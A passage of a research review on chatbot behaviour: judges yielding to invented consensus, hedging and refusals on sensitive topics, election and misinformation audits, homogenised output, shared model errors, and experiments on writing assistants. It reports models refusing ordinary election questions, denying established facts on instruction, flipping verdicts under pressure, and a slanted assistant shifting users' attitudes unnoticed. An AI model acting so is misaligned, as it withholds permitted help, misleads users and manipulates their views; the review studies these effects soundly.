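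*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, comes closer by testing models against an invented consensus. Nine models judged questions such as whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. The researchers then challenged each verdict by expressing mild doubt, giving a counterargument, citing an expert, or claiming that three independent reviewers all disagreed. The invented reviewers were the most effective opening challenge, after which judges kept about 73% of their verdicts, compared with nearly 80% after each of the other three. Where the correct verdict was known, most changes were away from it.

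Models can evidently give weight to a majority that doesn't exist. However, the researchers selected cases on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and an unsure judge has good reason to listen to three reviewers. Three people's opinion of a label is also very different from scientific consensus.

The same study gives some reason for caution about audits that use model judges. In two of its tasks, judges rated how much a political answer hedged and how far it refused. With yes-or-no verdicts, the claim about three reviewers reversed 54% of judgements on hedging and 69% on refusal. Auditors don't normally challenge their judges' verdicts, and trivial changes, such as repeating the request, altered only 2–9% of verdicts across all tasks. Still, the judges' standards for hedging and refusal seem easy to change.

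### Hedging on settled and disputed questions

If models qualified their answers according to the evidence, they would do so rarely on settled facts and often where the evidence is divided. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, on ten topics ranging from gravity and the angles of a triangle to abortion and the French Revolution. Each model received 160 prompts, each repeated ten times. Every prompt stated the user's belief and then asked a yes-or-no question. In half of the prompts, the user also told the model to focus on evidence for or against that belief.

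Non-committal replies, including refusals, made up between 0 and 11% of answers across topics, models and settings, and most of the rates were zero. When the prompt gave no instruction to support or challenge the belief, the rates by model were:

| Model | Non-committal replies |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Apertus 70B | 0% |

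These figures understate ordinary hedging, because the prompts told the models to answer "Yes or No". A reply that answered "yes" and then heavily qualified it in the explanation would also count as committed.

Non-committal replies were concentrated on abortion and LGBT rights. The models showed no comparable tendency to hold back on whether the French Revolution harmed society overall or whether Averroes was the greatest philosopher in history, although these questions are at least as open to argument. In this small set of topics, reluctance to commit was more closely related to the sensitivity of the subject than to the state of the evidence.

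Models also followed instructions to deny established facts. The prompts told them to support or challenge the user's belief, and the instruction agreed with the facts in half of the prompts, so a model that always answered correctly would follow it 50% of the time. The models followed it 68% of the time for the question about gravity and 63% for one about DNA. If they were always right when the instruction agreed with the facts, they denied the facts about 36% and 26% of the time, respectively, when it didn't. Merely stating a belief influenced the models much less than an instruction did, which fits Cheon's finding that doubt alone did not make models abandon settled science.

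The BMJ Open audit suggests why users and researchers can disagree about how much chatbots hedge. BMJ Group describes the answers as consistently confident, with few caveats or disclaimers. Yet Ticong reports that 179 of the 250 answers (72%) recommended a doctor or other expert. Both descriptions can be true if the chatbots rarely qualified their claims but usually added standard advice to consult an expert. Users would then see a caution in most answers but learn little from it about which claims were doubtful.

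The least reliable chatbot was also not the one that added the most disclaimers. Gemini recommended an expert most often (44 of 50 answers) and gave the fewest highly problematic answers, while ChatGPT recommended one least often (28 of 50). These figures compare chatbots with each other, so they don't show whether each one attached more disclaimers to its own riskier answers.

### Neutral answers that omit the scandal

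A model can avoid a subject without refusing to answer, by describing it in terms too general to offend anyone. Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, found this pattern in the free versions of eight chatbots. During 2025, experts asked the chatbots for short descriptions of 30 sensitive subjects in 15 countries, in English and in local languages. Other experts had written a reference paragraph on each subject. Evaluators scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Balance meant covering the relevant sides fairly, without motivated omissions, so a high balance score does not imply false balance.

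Countries' average scores for neutrality typically ranged from 3.75 to 4.69. Scores for balance were lower, from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil. The evaluators' notes help explain the gap. On Romanian healthcare, the chatbots described low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely left out the hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases behind much of the public's distrust. On secularism in France, they mentioned debates over headscarves but often omitted the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021 that shaped those debates. On West Papua, they tended to mention "long-standing tensions" without conveying how many allegations of abuse the security forces face.

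Such omissions can go unpenalized because the overall score was the plain average of the four dimensions. In a hypothetical case, an evasive paragraph scores 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, 4 for accuracy and 3 for balance, while a paragraph that names the scandals scores 5 for accuracy and 4 for each of the rest. Both average 4.25, so a developer who trained on the average would have no reason to prefer the more informative paragraph.

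Sensitivity may not be the main cause, though. Several chatbots described the persecution of LGBTQ+ people in Egypt in detail, including police raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this to decades of well-indexed human-rights reporting, and they found less detailed answers where the documentation was local or scattered. The prompts also asked for brief descriptions, and any paragraph on a national health system will leave out much. To show that the chatbots avoid scandals in particular, researchers would need to check whether they also omit equally specific facts that aren't embarrassing.

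### Refusals from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, chatbots often refused outright to answer questions about elections. PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024) reports on a test by the magazine Wired in which Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not name the winner. They declined questions about elections in any country and any period, while ChatGPT, Llama and Claude answered. Google had announced restrictions on election questions that March. Company policy directly explains Gemini's refusals, so we can't assume that raters' preferences explain the refusals in this test.

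By October 2026, AI companies had changed their election policies. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, sort the companies' approaches into four groups: adding facts from a trusted source, answering neutrally, sending the user elsewhere, and refusing. They observe that the leading companies now tend to answer questions about both voting procedures and candidates. OpenAI, for example, draws on Democracy Works, a provider of official voting information. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test how well the policies work.

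Other researchers have tested what chatbots do, although their measures differ:

| Date | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Who won the 2020 US election | Gemini and Copilot refused; ChatGPT, Llama and Claude answered |
| February 2025 | 250 answers on health from five chatbots | 2 refusals (0.8%), both from Meta AI |
| 2025 | False claims in the news, put to ten chatbots | No refusals |
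| 31 October–3 November 2026 | 576 answers to requests for voting advice from ChatGPT | A recommendation in 2 (0.3%) |
| 11–14 November 2026 | 616 answers on who the user should have voted for, from ChatGPT | A candidate named in 34 (5.5%) |

The last two rows come from researchers at Princeton University, who recruited about 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent the questions through the users' own accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in the final days before the midterm elections. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that a week after the vote, ChatGPT more often named the candidate who would have matched the user's priorities. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats.

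Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for advice cited Democracy Works, and none did afterwards. This suggests that OpenAI had special arrangements for the election period, which may also explain part of the change in recommendations.

A model can decline to name a candidate without avoiding the topic. If a voter cares most about the cost of childcare, an answer that sets out each candidate's childcare proposals gives them what they need to choose. The 0.3% is therefore the share of answers that gave explicit advice, and it doesn't measure how many were evasive. Answers can also influence voters without recommending anyone. When ChatGPT could use its memory of a user's past conversations, its answers before the election leaned slightly towards that user's own party (by 0.10 standard deviations), apparently through what they emphasised.

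Elsewhere, popular chatbots have been more willing to give voting advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, found that they do so when asked, often after a few questions about the user's views. The advice can be poor. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes tests by a Dutch regulator in which four chatbots directed voters to just two of the Netherlands' many parties in 56% of interactions. In tests before Hungary's 2026 election, ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of runs with a voter profile built from Tisza's own positions. Refusing to advise would have prevented these errors, but so would matching voters to parties correctly, as Erikson implies by arguing that voting advice should stay available with safeguards.

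### More answers, more false answers

Chatbots make errors even on simple questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit had sent some questions through a programming interface. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison with Claude's website gave similar results.

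Other audits give much higher rates. The same nonprofit found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions. Forum AI, a start-up that graded answers with its own model, found at least one in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Rankings also vary between audits. Grok had the most election errors in Forum AI's test and the largest share of problematic health answers in the BMJ Open audit, but the highest overall average from Dragomir and colleagues' experts. A single audit is therefore weak evidence about which chatbot is most reliable in general.

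NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, gave ten chatbots prompts based on false news claims. Some prompts were neutral, some assumed the claim was true, and some tried to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that false information appeared in 18% of responses in 2024 and 35% in 2025. In 2024 most of the chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, but a year later they answered every prompt.

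Part of such an increase can occur even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a chatbot declines 40 of 100 prompts and answers 60, with 18 false answers and 42 correct ones. If it then answers all 100 with the same accuracy, it gives 30 false answers and 70 correct ones. Both counts rise by two thirds. Whether users are better off depends on how much harm a false answer does and what they would have done after a refusal. Someone who gets no answer about a rumour may look it up or go on believing it.

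The real change had at least one other cause. Companies gave chatbots web search over the same period, and NewsGuard found that some of them drew on unreliable outlets, including Russian propaganda sites that imitate established publications. The comparison can't separate the effect of search from that of fewer refusals. The increase also varied by chatbot, with Gemini's share of false responses rising from 7% to 17% while Claude's stayed the same.

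NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results from a later test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked the six chatbots most used in the United States 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. For each story, one question asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than search engines did in their first page of links.

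An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. A simple count of caveats would have given credit to answers that failed this standard. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and described the supposed findings. Only in the sixth paragraph did it mention that it could not find official confirmation. The caveat was accurate, but a reader who stopped before reaching it would have believed the story.

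The 2025 and 2026 results don't form a trend, because the later test used different claims, covered fewer chatbots, and left out the prompts designed to defeat safeguards. They do show that chatbots can answer questions about propaganda and get most of them right. Better sources and checking can reduce false answers without bringing refusals back.

### Opposed errors

False balance and deference to consensus are opposite errors, and correcting one can cause the other. On a test with 80 questions where the evidence is strong and 20 where it is divided, a model that always asserted the majority view would handle the 80 well but overstate the case on the 20. A model that always presented two sides would handle the 20 well but give false balance on the 80. If the auditors dropped the 20 open questions, the first model would score 100% and the second zero. A developer who then trained for a high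 score could not tell from the score that the model had stopped distinguishing settled questions from open ones.

Audits of false balance tend to have this gap because auditors need questions with a known answer. The BMJ Open audit counted a reply to a closed question as correct if it agreed with the scientific consensus, and Cheon's factual questions work the same way. That standard is sensible for 5G and cancer, but in nutrition, where expert advice rests on weaker evidence, it could reward a model for being more certain than the experts.

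Written rules have the same problem. In response to the propaganda test, OpenAI pointed NPR to the latest version of its Model Spec, under which the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. A model that assesses the evidence for each position will avoid both false balance and undue deference to official views. But if it treats official endorsement as a measure of support, it will dismiss a user who brings two sound new trials against a guideline, even though it avoids false balance.

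Avoidance and falsehood are similarly opposed, but a chatbot can do both, refusing questions it could answer and guessing at ones it can't. A test that reports only one of these errors rewards the other. Auditors can prevent this by counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, much as *IatroBench* scored harm from omissions apart from harm caused by what the models wrote. Referrals also need their own count, because a link to the official registration page is a good answer for someone who needs a deadline, but a similar link is an evasion if they asked how two candidates differ on childcare.

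## Measurements of sameness in model answers and human writing

Homogenised framing is a resemblance between answers, so researchers measure it by comparing many answers to the same open-ended request. They also need to know how similar people's answers to that request would be, which the best-known study of sameness in AI models did not measure.

### How to measure sameness

The most common method uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts with lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

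similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. Two texts with the same list score 1, and unrelated texts usually score near 0. Fifty answers to one request make 1,225 pairs, and the average score over those pairs summarises how alike the answers are.

Two answers can get a high similarity score because they share an idea, or only because they share a topic, length and tone. Suppose pairs with the same idea average 0.85 and pairs with different ideas average 0.70. If the overall average is 0.80, two thirds of the pairs share an idea. If same-idea pairs averaged 0.95 instead, the same overall average would mean that only 40% did.

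Clustering algorithms go further and sort the answers into groups whose embeddings lie close together. The number of groups depends partly on the algorithm's settings, and a group may reflect wording more than ideas. A more direct method is to read each answer, record its main idea and calculate the effective number of ideas:

effective number = 2^entropy

With entropy in bits, the effective number is 2 when answers about the stadium are split evenly between cost and traffic, and 1 when everyone gets the cost answer. If three ideas have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the effective number is only about 1.9, because rare ideas add little to it.

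Different measures of sameness can give conflicting results. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 25 dimensions and found that they share meaning but differ in form. Embedding similarity hides this distinction.

Under any measure of similarity, an assistant narrows the range of writing only if its answers are more alike than what people would have written without it. Wedding speeches that people write on their own also resemble one another, since most describe a friendship and end with a toast.

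### "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. Of these, 58% involved creative writing and 15% brainstorming. The researchers tested more than 70 models and report results for 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 of the requests 50 times each, with settings that allowed considerable randomness.

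When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests averaged between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two versions of the Qwen model produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

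Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight different models. They warn that repeated exposure to such similar output could make human thought more uniform in the long run.

One example was a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* reported that "only two dominant clusters emerged".

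### One river, many tributaries

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this description was wrong. They asked 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times each. Three clustering methods produced between 4 and 52 groups per topic. The two-dimensional plots captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, so they made the answers look simpler than they were.

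Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model read the metaphors and record what each one compared time to. They did this for their own answers and for answers from 43 models that the original researchers had shared. An answer could contain several comparisons, so the shares can total more than 100%.

| | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 750 | 2,150 |
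| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The answers contain one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters, but this is hardly more reassuring. Of the newer models' 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86. Two users who each received one of these answers at random would both read about a river roughly 72% of the time. Much of the apparent variety in the full set came from five models that often listed several metaphors instead of giving one.

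However, time was the least diverse of the 12 topics when the researchers compared each model's answers with one another. In a separate analysis, a model labelled answers on all 12 topics, and the most common idea accounted for 48% of those it could classify.

### The missing human baseline

The comparison with unrelated requests is a weak test of sameness, because answers to such different requests would have little in common whoever wrote them. One request asks for a blurb for an invented religion, and another asks what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a model label each answer's main idea.

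| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported in *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, found by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, found by labelling | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Still, the pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The test in the first row used a sampling method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

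This remaining difference shows that models often repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people. A hundred human answers would also include some pairs with the same idea, so they would also score higher than pairs chosen for their differences. People also compare time to a river, a metaphor that Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus. They point out that people also give similar answers when a request invites it, such as completing the phrase "as busy as a".

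The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has a similar problem. The count would be one if every model's answers were completely distinct from the others', and about 22 if the answers gave no clue to which model wrote them. It is hard to call eight high or low without knowing how many of 25 independent writers would appear in such a group.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Other tasks provide some evidence. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were. In the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, three of the four small models gave more uniform answers than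 people did.

The claim that individual models repeat themselves has held up well. The new set of answers, which included some from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. A more cautiously worded version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the two groups as regions of a plot and the score for unrelated requests as only a reference point.

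### Can users ask for more variety?

The two studies also disagree about the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as calling for the problem to be solved in training, because the special sampling method left most of the similarity in place. But they note that this method had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence that other methods that leave the model unchanged would fail too.

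Of five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, the most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, which measures how many independent directions their embeddings vary in, from 44 to 120. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because this wording produced the shortest ones.

The effect on ideas was less clear. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could easily explain, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. The study did not test the quality of the new metaphors. As with Verbalized Sampling, a different prompt produced more varied answers, though perhaps fewer new ideas than the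 embeddings suggest. Developers could add such wording to prompts automatically, so that users wouldn't have to know about it.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Reward models could contribute to sameness even if human raters had no preference for sameness. If people like two openings for a wedding speech equally but the reward model mistakenly scores one slightly higher, training amplifies that error just as it would a real preference.

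Jiang and colleagues tested how well automatic scores match human ones. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four model judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed.

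The paper concludes that automatic scorers are poorly calibrated for equally good answers, but some of the drop in their correlation with human ratings would occur with any imperfect scorer. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's scores equal those ratings plus random error of the same size. The correlation between the scores and the ratings is about 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, where the ratings vary only half as much, the same error reduces the correlation to about 0.45 because there is less difference in quality to detect.

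The error could still be harmful, because when two answers are nearly tied, it may account for much of the difference between their scores. To find out whether the error consistently favours one kind of answer, researchers would have to check which of the equally good answers the reward models prefer and whether those answers become more common after training.

### Mistakes that models share

Repetition is more obviously harmful when the repeated answer is wrong, because people who rely on different assistants may then fail to correct one another. Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

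| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone who consults two leading assistants may therefore get a less independent second opinion than the different brand names suggest.

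Random guessing is a generous baseline here, as unrelated requests were for metaphors, because wrong options in a test are rarely equally tempting and people who don't know the answer often choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes many of the shared errors in its own test to attractive wrong options. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error, which could also raise the figures, especially for the best models. The study shows that models' errors are far from independent, but without human answers to the same questions it can't show that they are less independent than people's.

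Shared errors also distort evaluations that use a model as the judge. For example, a judge might be right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 70, with both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15 (60%, as on Helm), the judge marks those nine as correct. It also marks as wrong the five questions that only the weaker model got right, so the weaker model scores 74 instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found that, throughout the leaderboards, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

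In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms ranked real CVs with randomly chosen models, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But all the firms used the same job description, so even careful human recruiters would have agreed that some applicants were unsuitable. The gap between 20% and 0.3% therefore combines shared mistakes with justified agreement.

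### College application essays before and after ChatGPT

Sameness in AI answers matters more if it carries over into what people write. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements by 372,793 applicants to four US universities from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Applicants are supposed to use these essays to show what sets them apart.

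After the release, the words within each essay became more varied, but the ideas became less varied, both between sentences in the same essay and between essays. All these trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups.

Other things also changed between the two periods. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. That gave some applicants a new reason to write about similar experiences, with or without AI. An earlier version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, reports that checks ruled out existing trends and effects of the pandemic, but such checks can't rule out every change that came at about the same time as ChatGPT. And with so many essays, even a difference too small for an admissions officer to notice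 could be statistically significant.

Comparing whole applicant pools also can't show how strongly AI affected the people who used it. If 30% of applicants used AI, only 9% of all pairs of essays would come from two AI users, so the pool's average similarity might barely change even if those applicants' essays had become very alike.

Moon and colleagues therefore also ran three controlled experiments, which included some applicants from the original data. AI use again made the words more varied and the ideas less varied. According to an opinion article in To Vima, participants uploaded essays from before 2022 and used AI either to revise them or to write new ones. Revised essays stayed more distinct than essays the AI wrote from scratch. The experiments are better evidence of cause than the comparison over time. A meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative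 AI is making human creative output more uniform* also found that AI use makes people's creative work more alike.

### Raters and varied words

The admissions study is the most relevant to what raters reward. Raters judged the later essays to be more creative, although the ideas in them were less varied. Moon and colleagues attribute this to more varied vocabulary, which was associated with higher creativity ratings and outweighed the effect of less varied ideas.

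The pattern held even when human and AI raters considered many essays together, which gave them a chance to notice the repetition. To Vima reports that a model trained on experts' ratings learned the same preference for varied words, and kept it when given more essays for comparison. If this applies to AI answers too, showing raters several answers at once won't be enough to make them reward different ideas.

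The explanation rests on a statistical association between essay features and ratings. Essays with a richer vocabulary may also be clearer or better organised, and raters may have responded to that. A stronger test would change an essay's vocabulary while keeping its ideas and organisation the same. The result also appears to conflict with typicality bias, the preference for predictable text, because a varied vocabulary seems less predictable. Both could hold if raters like varied words in familiar arguments, or if they judge creativity differently from helpfulness.

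### When style converges but meaning does not

*The shrinking landscape of linguistic diversity in the age of large language models*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, appears to have found the opposite, that AI makes style more uniform and leaves meaning mostly intact. Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts by people.

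Rewriting reduced variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study. In 87% of cases, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original.

Moon and colleagues measured the variety of words within an essay, whereas Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another in complexity. Suppose that the essays in a group each used between 180 and 320 different words before AI editing and between 290 and 310 afterwards. The typical essay would have a richer vocabulary, but the essays would be more alike. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of 81,663 applications to one selective university, fits this explanation. It found that surface features of the essays converged after 2023, most of all among rejected applicants and those with application fee waivers.

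The difference in meaning plausibly arises because the user supplies the ideas when asking for a rewrite of a finished text, whereas the model has to supply them when asked for a new essay. Someone who uses an assistant only to polish a draft may therefore lose some of their individual style without adopting anyone else's argument.

When rewriting removed style from texts, computer models became on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics. The link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened, while the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained. Nature Asia suggests that language-based assessments in mental healthcare and recruitment could become less reliable. Some writers might welcome this, since it makes it harder for an employer to infer their personality from a cover letter.

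Sourati and colleagues also looked at how writing changed over time. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared and a continuing effect as people used language models more. This part of the study has the same weakness as the comparison of admissions essays. The rewriting test avoids that weakness by comparing the same text with and without AI editing, but the three models it used are now old.

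*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues more broadly that because language models now help people articulate and justify their thoughts, relying on them could narrow thinking as well as expression. The rewriting test gives this little support, since the rewrites mostly preserved meaning. The admissions experiments fit it better, but they measured the ideas in essays, which may be more conventional than the applicants' own thinking.

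### Possible causes of the sameness

None of these studies isolates raters' preferences as the cause of the sameness. Jiang and colleagues list several other possible causes of the similarity between models, including shared training data and training on text that other models wrote. A model could also learn to compare time to a river because so many human authors have. The studies of human writing tested finished assistants, so they can show how using AI affects people's writing but not which stage of training made the AI's output uniform.

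Wu and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and that the difference was larger in models trained with RLHF. This suggests that RLHF reduces variety, but not necessarily because raters prefer sameness. To test whether they do and whether it matters, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings adjusted to remove any preference for familiar text, and compare how often each copy repeats itself.

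## Experiments on the people who read and write with AI

Experiments can show how uniform AI text affects people even if nobody knows which stage of training makes it uniform. These experiments usually assign some people at random to use an AI model or read its text, then compare them with people who don't use one or who read something else.

### Better stories, less variety

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early online experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social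 dilemma, in which each writer gains by accepting help while the group produces a narrower range of new work.

This experiment found both parts of the suspected pattern of homogenised framing: the same stories were rated higher individually and were less varied as a set. It doesn't show that such ratings would train a model to be repetitive, because the evaluators were judging people's stories. Whether the loss of variety matters depends partly on who reads the stories. Suppose 100 writers working alone produce 50 different plots, rated 3.0 on average, and with AI ideas they produce 20, rated 3.3 on average. Someone who reads one story is better off with the AI ideas, but an editor who wants 30 different plots for an anthology can't find them.

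The loss may be avoidable. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that the effects on quality, diversity and satisfaction depend on how people and AI work together. For example, a writer who asks AI to criticize a finished draft has already chosen the plot.

### Essays that stop taking sides

AI help can also change what a writer argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available to use as they liked. Among people who used the model extensively, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on the question. These heavy users were also significantly more likely to say that their essay was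 less creative and not in their own voice.

This looks like false balance spreading from assistants to the people who use them, but a neutral answer may be the right one to such a broad question. Self-selection could also explain the result, because the experiment assigned access to the model at random but let people choose how much to use it. Of the 55 people with access, 27 used it heavily and 28 used it lightly or not at all. People with no strong view about money might have written a neutral essay anyway, and might also have been happy to let the model write it. Comparing all 55 with the 45 without access would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

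The 70% is also a relative increase in a group of only 27 people. If 30% of their essays would otherwise have been neutral, the increase brings the share to 51%, or about six more essays. If 10% would have been neutral, it brings the share to 17%, or about two more essays.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions that ranged from general revision to correcting only the grammar. They then compared the models' revisions with the students'.

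The students made small changes that moved their essays in different directions, as measured by embeddings. The models made larger changes and moved the essays in a common direction, whichever company's model did the editing. The AI-revised essays were unlike any that the students had written, and the models changed the meaning significantly even when asked for only minimal or grammatical edits. This is good evidence of homogenised framing, because each draft has both a human and an AI revision.

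In one example, a student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. Such a text could still get a high similarity score because the topic and most of the words stay the same. Sourati and colleagues relied on similarity scores to find that AI rewriting mostly preserves meaning, so they may have missed changes that matter to the writer.

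Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference. A separate analysis had identified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. These reviews gave less weight to the clarity and significance of the research and scored papers a point higher on average. If many reviewers apply the same unusual criteria, their errors won't cancel out. But this was not an experiment, and reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient or may have received different papers.

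### When an assistant's slant reaches the writer

An assistant's suggestions can also influence what writers believe. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reports on a study in which people wrote with a slanted assistant. In a survey after the task, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them had not noticed the slant or its influence. The assistant had a stronger effect than similar suggestions shown as fixed text. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

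The study is relevant to homogenised framing because an assistant used by millions could push all of them the same way. It measures the effect of a slanted assistant, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary assistants are slanted. Most users didn't notice the slant, so raters who see one answer at a time could miss it too.

### Accurate history with a slant

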